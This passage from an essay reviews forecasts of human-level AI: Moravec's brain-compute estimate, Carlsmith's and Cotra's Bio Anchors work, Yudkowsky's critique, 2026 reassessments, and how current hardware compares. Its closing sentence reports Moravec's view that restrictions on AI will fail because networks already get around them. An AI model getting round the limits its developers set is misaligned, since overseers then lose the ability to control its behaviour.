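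Carlsmith treated these high figures as weak evidence, with good reason. Nearly all the computation in the salamander network happens in its first layer, which takes about the same amount however many cells the network predicts. The total comes to about 2 billion FLOP/s per cell if divided among the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, but only about 10 million if divided among 2,500 cells, which one of the network's developers thought feasible. Carlsmith used the lower figure but admitted that he had no clear way to choose.

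He also compared the network with programs that classify photographs. One, EfficientNet-B2, can sort ten colour images a second into a thousand categories using about 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses twice that on black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels. Predicting every spike evidently takes more computation than extracting useful information from an image, and Moravec had estimated only the computation needed for the latter. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

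Carlsmith's report also gives a modern example that supports Moravec's reply to Sandberg, that the amount of switching in a system is a poor guide to its useful work. A V100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 20 billion transistors that can switch a billion times a second. Counting each switch as one operation would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14, which is 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful work in the same way.

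Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is less than 10%. His central figure is ten times Moravec's, and he reached it mainly by different methods.

### From running a brain to training one

All these figures are speeds for running a finished program. Modern AI programs acquire their abilities through training, in which they run repeatedly on examples while an algorithm adjusts their internal numbers, or parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Carlsmith gave the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

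Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his brain estimate to forecast when somebody could afford to train a human-level system. In her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, she estimates the training compute from several biological quantities. The blogger Scott Alexander summarizes her steps in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

The simplest anchor is the number of operations a human brain performs from birth to age thirty. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Moravec's 10^14 operations a second the total is about 10^23. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, also took about 10^23 operations. Cotra, who called this the lifetime anchor, used Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second and got 10^24.

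GPT-3 was much less capable than a thirty-year-old, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2020. One explanation is that children don't start from scratch, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. She put most of her weight on neural networks about as large as the brain, which she assumed would need 10^16 FLOP/s to run because engineers would be somewhat less efficient than nature. She used measured relations between a network's size and the training it needs to estimate that training one would take 10^30 to 10^36 FLOP. The low end applies if feedback on the system's performance arrives within minutes, and the high end if it takes years.

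Moravec had in mind a training machine 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer. It would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, slightly more than the lifetime anchor but 300,000 times less than the smallest of Cotra's neural-network anchors.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that, every two to three years, better methods would halve the computation needed. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, whereas Moravec had assumed a budget of no more than $1,000. She gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Her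 median should therefore be compared with Moravec's dates of 2038 to 2048 for machines that match people, not with his date for cheap hardware.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, thought that both forecasters had asked the wrong question. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. In it he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

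- how much computing power is available, which a forecaster can plot on a graph;
- how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to plot;
- how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

Ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin the forecast. Hanson and Moravec (1998) had argued over part of this when Hanson said that, in fields limited by knowledge, AI need not advance as fast as computers. Yudkowsky adds that the required computing power falls as knowledge grows, so the brain's speed cannot serve as a fixed target.

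He illustrated this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to compare amounts of computation, since brains and AI programs also use computation differently. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because developers had repeatedly improved neural networks by giving them more computation, whereas nobody improves a program by supplying the chip with more power. But his argument about the three unknowns does not depend on the analogy.

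Cotra's model did account for growing knowledge, by assuming that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky answered that new methods do more than make old ones more efficient. He calculated that her rate implied the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he found absurd. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, objected that most of the critique attacked assumptions about how AI would develop that Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

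Yudkowsky also conceded to his imaginary opponents that he had been inconsistent in calling Cotra's estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, since the errors of an uninformative method should not have a known direction. He revised his position to say that the method provides very little information, and that he expected AI sooner for separate reasons.

### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

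Yudkowsky's dialogue opens with Moravec announcing in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He took Moravec to expect major effects from AI between the two hardware dates in *Mind Children*, 2010 and 2030. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, pointed out that the 1998 paper gives a date only for cheap hardware, which it treats as a prerequisite for the research to properly begin. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, found that Moravec had allowed up to fifty years in the book for machines to surpass people.

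They were right. Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s he thought AI was unlikely to get even a supercomputer, so he had no reason to expect AI to arrive with the first machine that was fast enough. Yudkowsky replied only that Moravec might have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998. The correction does not resolve the three unknowns, which would undermine a forecast for 2038 just as much. But it does undermine the essay's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*, because Moravec's actual dates had not yet arrived in 2021. Christiano added that anyone who says a method never works should compare its record with that of some alternative.

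Carl Shulman, a researcher who also works on AI forecasting, defended the attention to computing power. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He added that better algorithms often depend on faster machines, which let researchers run more experiments. In his view, forecasters should also consider labour and time, but computing power deserves "pride of place". Moravec made a similar claim in his 1998 abstract, that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

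Another reader doubted that old algorithms could match new ones on any reasonable amount of hardware. A chess experiment that Christiano had commissioned offers some support to both sides. It compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program that could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning to less than a thousandth, so by that test hardware had contributed more. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. Whether hardware or algorithms look more important therefore depends on whether one asks how cheaply an old result can be reproduced or what made a new result possible.

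### Cotra's growth rates, six years on

In February 2026 Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He wrote that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and he attributed the error to one input. His figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used data from the research group Epoch AI. Effective compute is the available computation multiplied by how efficiently developers can use it.

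| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 × | 3.6 × |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 × | 3.0 × |
| Effective compute | 3.6 × | 10.7 × |

The assumed 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^33, the middle of Cotra's neural-network anchors, would take 18 years at 3.6 times a year and just under 10 years at 10.7 times. Cotra's median was later than this rough calculation suggests, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

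Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and relied mainly on one study. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because she thought a human-level system would be harder to improve than an image classifier. Alexander pointed to later research that found methods improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

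Alexander took this as a partial vindication of Cotra, since correcting one or two numbers gives a forecast that matches current opinion. But current opinion is itself a forecast, so the match cannot show that 2030 is right. Since 2024, developers have greatly improved their models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which raises performance without a larger training run. Readers who sided with Yudkowsky objected that this was just the kind of change he had warned about, but Alexander considered it too small to count as a new paradigm.

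They also distrusted the anchors. One of them, 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate of all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, and it treats every animal as a nematode worm. They argued that a procedure that produces such a number gives little reason to trust the other anchors. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the human-brain anchor with feedback after hours or days barely changes the date.

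Moravec put most of his effort into estimating the brain's computing power, which has little effect on the date, and his method did not account for algorithmic progress. At a threefold improvement each year, the computation needed to train a system to a given standard falls about 59,000-fold in a decade, which is more than the gap between his estimate and the lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's. Yudkowsky was therefore right that nobody could get a date for human-level AI from the brain's speed and the price of computers. He was too pessimistic about measuring the growth of knowledge, since Epoch AI has estimated part of it, though from data that Cotra did not have in 2020 and Moravec could not have had in 1998.

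## What the 2020s showed

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to be more than fast enough to match the brain by about 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, passed 10^14 floating-point operations a second in 2005. The laboratory used it to simulate nuclear weapons, which is consistent with Moravec's remark that physical simulations keep such machines busy. He expected cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, and whether it has done so depends on what one counts.

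### What $1,000 buys

Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, in January 2025 at $999. A graphics card has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once, which suits both drawing images and running neural networks. It calculates faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more fit on a chip.

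The card's figures below come from Nvidia's specifications. The last row gives an upper limit on the instructions per second of AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X, a general-purpose processor launched in 2024 at $649, calculated as 16 cores × 8 instructions per clock cycle × 5.7 billion cycles a second.

| Chip and what is counted | Per second | Share of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080, 64-bit arithmetic | 0.9 trillion | 0.9% |
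| RTX 5080, 32-bit arithmetic | 56 trillion | 56% |
| RTX 5080, 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 113 trillion | 113% |
| RTX 5080, 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 225 trillion | 225% |
| RTX 5080, 4-bit matrix arithmetic | 900 trillion | 900% |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, instructions | 0.73 trillion | 0.7% |

Real programs don't reach the processor's maximum speed. If they complete two to four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, the chip runs at 160,000 to 320,000 MIPS, which is 300 to 600 times too slow. The graphics card does little better when measured in instructions, at about 0.9 trillion a second, or 900,000 MIPS. The 56 trillion in the table is about 64 times that, because each instruction goes to 32 arithmetic units and each unit can do a multiplication and an addition.

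Moravec's method gives reasons both for and against counting a graphics card's specialised computing power. He rated the brain by the smallest universal computer that could mimic its behaviour, and he credited Deep Blue with only about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power, although its chess chips did work equivalent to 3 million MIPS. By that rule, the matrix figures shouldn't count, because those circuits can only multiply grids of numbers. But he based his estimate on finding edges in an image, and a graphics card is very good at repeating a few steps for every pixel. The 32-bit row is probably the fairest comparison. It misses by less than a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

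With the conversion that Grace (2015) used, 100 million MIPS is only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Nvidia reached that in 2020 with the RTX 3080, at a list price of $699.

Moravec was also writing in 1998 dollars. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list generated for an interviewer, Gwern Branwen puts $1,000 of 1998 at about $2,229 today. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999, performs 105 trillion 32-bit operations a second. That meets the forecast in the middle of the decade Moravec named, though shops often charged far more for the card and the buyer still needs a computer to run it. By the same measure, his 1988 forecast, for a tenth of the speed, was too cautious, though Branwen calls it "remarkably accurate". A $699 card passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2017, thirteen years before Moravec's date.

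Starting from the 500 MIPS of 1998, the 32-bit figure implies a doubling every 19 months, and the processor's ceiling implies one every 30 months. The two rates diverged in the mid-2000s, when faster clocks began to produce more heat than a chip could shed. Manufacturers used their extra transistors for units that work in parallel, which helps only with jobs that divide into many similar pieces, as vision and neural networks do but most other software doesn't. If general-purpose processors kept doubling in speed every 30 months, a cheap one would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2042.

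Moravec's forecast relied on single-electron transistors and quantum dots for the last ten doublings. Neither replaced ordinary silicon transistors, which manufacturers kept shrinking for much longer than he thought possible.

### Memory fell behind

Moravec recalled in 2004 that his vision work in the early 1970s had taught him he needed "enormously more memory" as well as speed. He estimated the brain's memory at one byte per synapse, or 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes). The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, 1/6,250 of that. Ordinary PC memory cost roughly $3 a gigabyte in mid-2025, before a shortage raised prices, so 100 terabytes would have cost about $300,000, which means the forecast is wrong on memory by a factor of hundreds.

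Moravec expected computers to keep a ratio of one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which lets a machine run through its whole memory in about a second. He named video processors among the exceptions, since they have many MIPS for each megabyte. AI developers later built their field on descendants of those chips.

The card also reads its memory slowly compared with how fast it calculates. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses and do one multiplication and one addition with it. The RTX 5080 reads 960 gigabytes a second, or 480 billion parameters at two bytes each, which is enough for 0.96 trillion operations a second. Its 16-bit circuits could do 113 trillion a second, so more than 99% of their capacity goes unused. If the card had 100 terabytes of memory at the same reading speed, reading all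 of it once would take 104 seconds.

One way around this is to serve many people at once, because the chip can keep its arithmetic units busy by reading each parameter once and using it in about 120 conversations. Another is to use only part of the network for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. This reduces the amount of reading, but the owner still has to store all trillion parameters.

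Holding 100 terabytes, Moravec's estimate for one brain, in fast memory would take about five of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks. Each rack has 72 processors with about 20 terabytes between them and costs millions of dollars. Together, the five racks would perform about 9 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, roughly 9,000 times the speed Moravec thought was needed to match a brain.

The 100-terabyte figure may also be far too high. Kimi K2, which can hold a conversation and write software, would fit into one terabyte at a byte per parameter. Nobody knows whether a machine with the full range of human skills would need all 100.

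### Who paid for the computers

Moravec thought AI would have to wait until the necessary computing power became affordable, and for a while it did. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current wave of neural networks, on two gaming graphics cards that sold for around $500 each. Together the cards ran at about 3 trillion operations a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

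After that, investors stopped waiting to put money into AI. In 1998 Moravec had told Villa that too few people believed in AI to fund a crash project costing hundreds of millions of dollars. For 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Fortune, October 2026). Not all of that is for AI, but the total is still more than a thousand times the cost of the project Moravec described.

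Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every 9 months since 2024. If price-performance followed its trend of doubling every 19 months, it would explain about half of those doublings. The rest came from buyers spending more, which Moravec's graph of computing per $1,000 leaves out.

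Moravec's $1,000 threshold assumed one machine doing one person's job. A data centre shares each machine among many customers, so it doesn't have to be cheap enough for any one of them to buy. The memory problem also favours sharing, because a large model uses its chips efficiently only when it serves many people at once. Grace was right that AI never needed hardware as cheap as Moravec's to be profitable, although she had in mind one expensive machine replacing one expensive worker.

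Moravec foresaw how developers would divide the work between large and small computers. He pointed out that each animal has to learn for itself, whereas one robot's learning can be copied to another. He expected factory computers to "distill the results into efficient programs and arrays of settings" for the robots to use. Developers now train one set of parameters and copy it to every computer that runs the model. They also use the word "distill" for training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one.

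Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 32,000 years on one of Moravec's brain-equivalent machines and 32 years on the factory computer he imagined, which had 1,000 times the power. Finishing in 90 days would require about 130,000 times the power of the brain-equivalent machine. But 10^26 is only one ten-thousandth of the smallest of the neural-network anchors on which Cotra put most of her weight.

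Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) placed models and tests on a single scale of ability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Crox's assessment of Bio Anchors. At a doubling every 19 months, computing per dollar takes about four years to grow sixfold.

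These figures count against the claim in Moravec's abstract that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. They don't refute it, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing power, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Shulman had defended the importance of hardware against Yudkowsky on the same grounds. This argument may be correct, but forecasters can no longer predict the rate of AI progress from hardware prices alone.

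### The order of the skills

Moravec compared the progress of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. In his account, the water had reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving by 1998, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction would be among the last peaks it covered. He was right about chess, but theorem proving turned out to be much harder than it looked.

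Computers could prove some theorems by 1998, but they took another 28 years to reach the most famous problems. The program EQP's algebra proof of 1996 took about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, or a second and a half of work for a machine with Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was found with AI. The same month, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, The Quantum Insider, November 2026).

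Computers had already matched people in part of social interaction, which Moravec placed among the last human abilities they would reach. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. The participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, 73% of the time. Typed conversation with a stranger is a small part of social life, and five minutes of it doesn't test whether a machine can read a face or keep up a friendship. But Moravec's order would still lead one to expect much less social ability from machines that could not yet do research mathematics.

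Hand-eye coordination has remained difficult for robots, as Moravec predicted. *Task Adaptation of Vision-Language-Action Model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest where a simulated two-armed robot attempts 50 household chores. The entry earned 26% of the available credit. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that developers were training robot hands mainly on video. Human hands depend on touch. Each has about 17,000 sensors in its skin, and almost nobody has recorded what those sensors detect.

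Brooks's argument suggests why machines gained skills in a different order than Moravec predicted. Moravec ranked skills by how much computing they take, but a program that learns also needs examples. People had already put trillions of words online that a language model could learn from, including arguments, jokes and proofs. In mathematics, software can also check the answers. A robot learning to handle a cup has to produce its own data by trial and error, which is slow. Moravec had hoped a commercial robot industry would collect this data, but that industry stayed small.

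In April 2026 Moravec told a visiting journalist that his Roborock vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the visit.

### Moravec's own verdict

Moravec had given no interviews for many years. The journalist who interviewed him was from New York Magazine, according to *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026), and found a retired man of 77 who spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and spaceships. Asked about his forecast, he told the journalist that things are broadly on track and won't take long, according to a quotation in Huxiu. Handley paraphrases him as finding progress even faster than expected. Huxiu's version is probably closer to what he said, because it is a quotation.

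Moravec told the journalist that he had been wrong about how the programs would work. According to Huxiu, he had expected an advanced AI to be made of human-designed modules, each coding for a particular ability and allowing or forbidding particular behaviour. Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take them seriously. They reminded him of a cargo cult, in which people build a bamboo control tower and hope that aeroplanes will come. He was astonished that such networks passed the Turing test.

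The 1998 paper was closer to the truth than this suggests. Moravec wrote that above 100 MIPS a program has too many parameters for a programmer to set by hand, so learning does it better, and that learning would matter more as computers grew. He described Sphinx II, a speech recognizer whose word detectors were trained on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. He did not foresee that learning would also take over the design of a program's parts. Engineers designed Sphinx II's detectors, and training set only their parameters. Nobody specifies which abilities a language model will have or where in the network they will be.

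This mistake made his timetable easier to meet. Bostrom had objected in 1998 that nobody could write an efficient substitute for a piece of cortex without first knowing what it does. The objection doesn't apply to networks that learn their abilities from data, because their builders don't need that knowledge. But the builders also have less control over the result. Moravec had assumed that people would write every detail of a robot's motives into its program, and he told the journalist that he doubts restrictions will work because networks already get around them.
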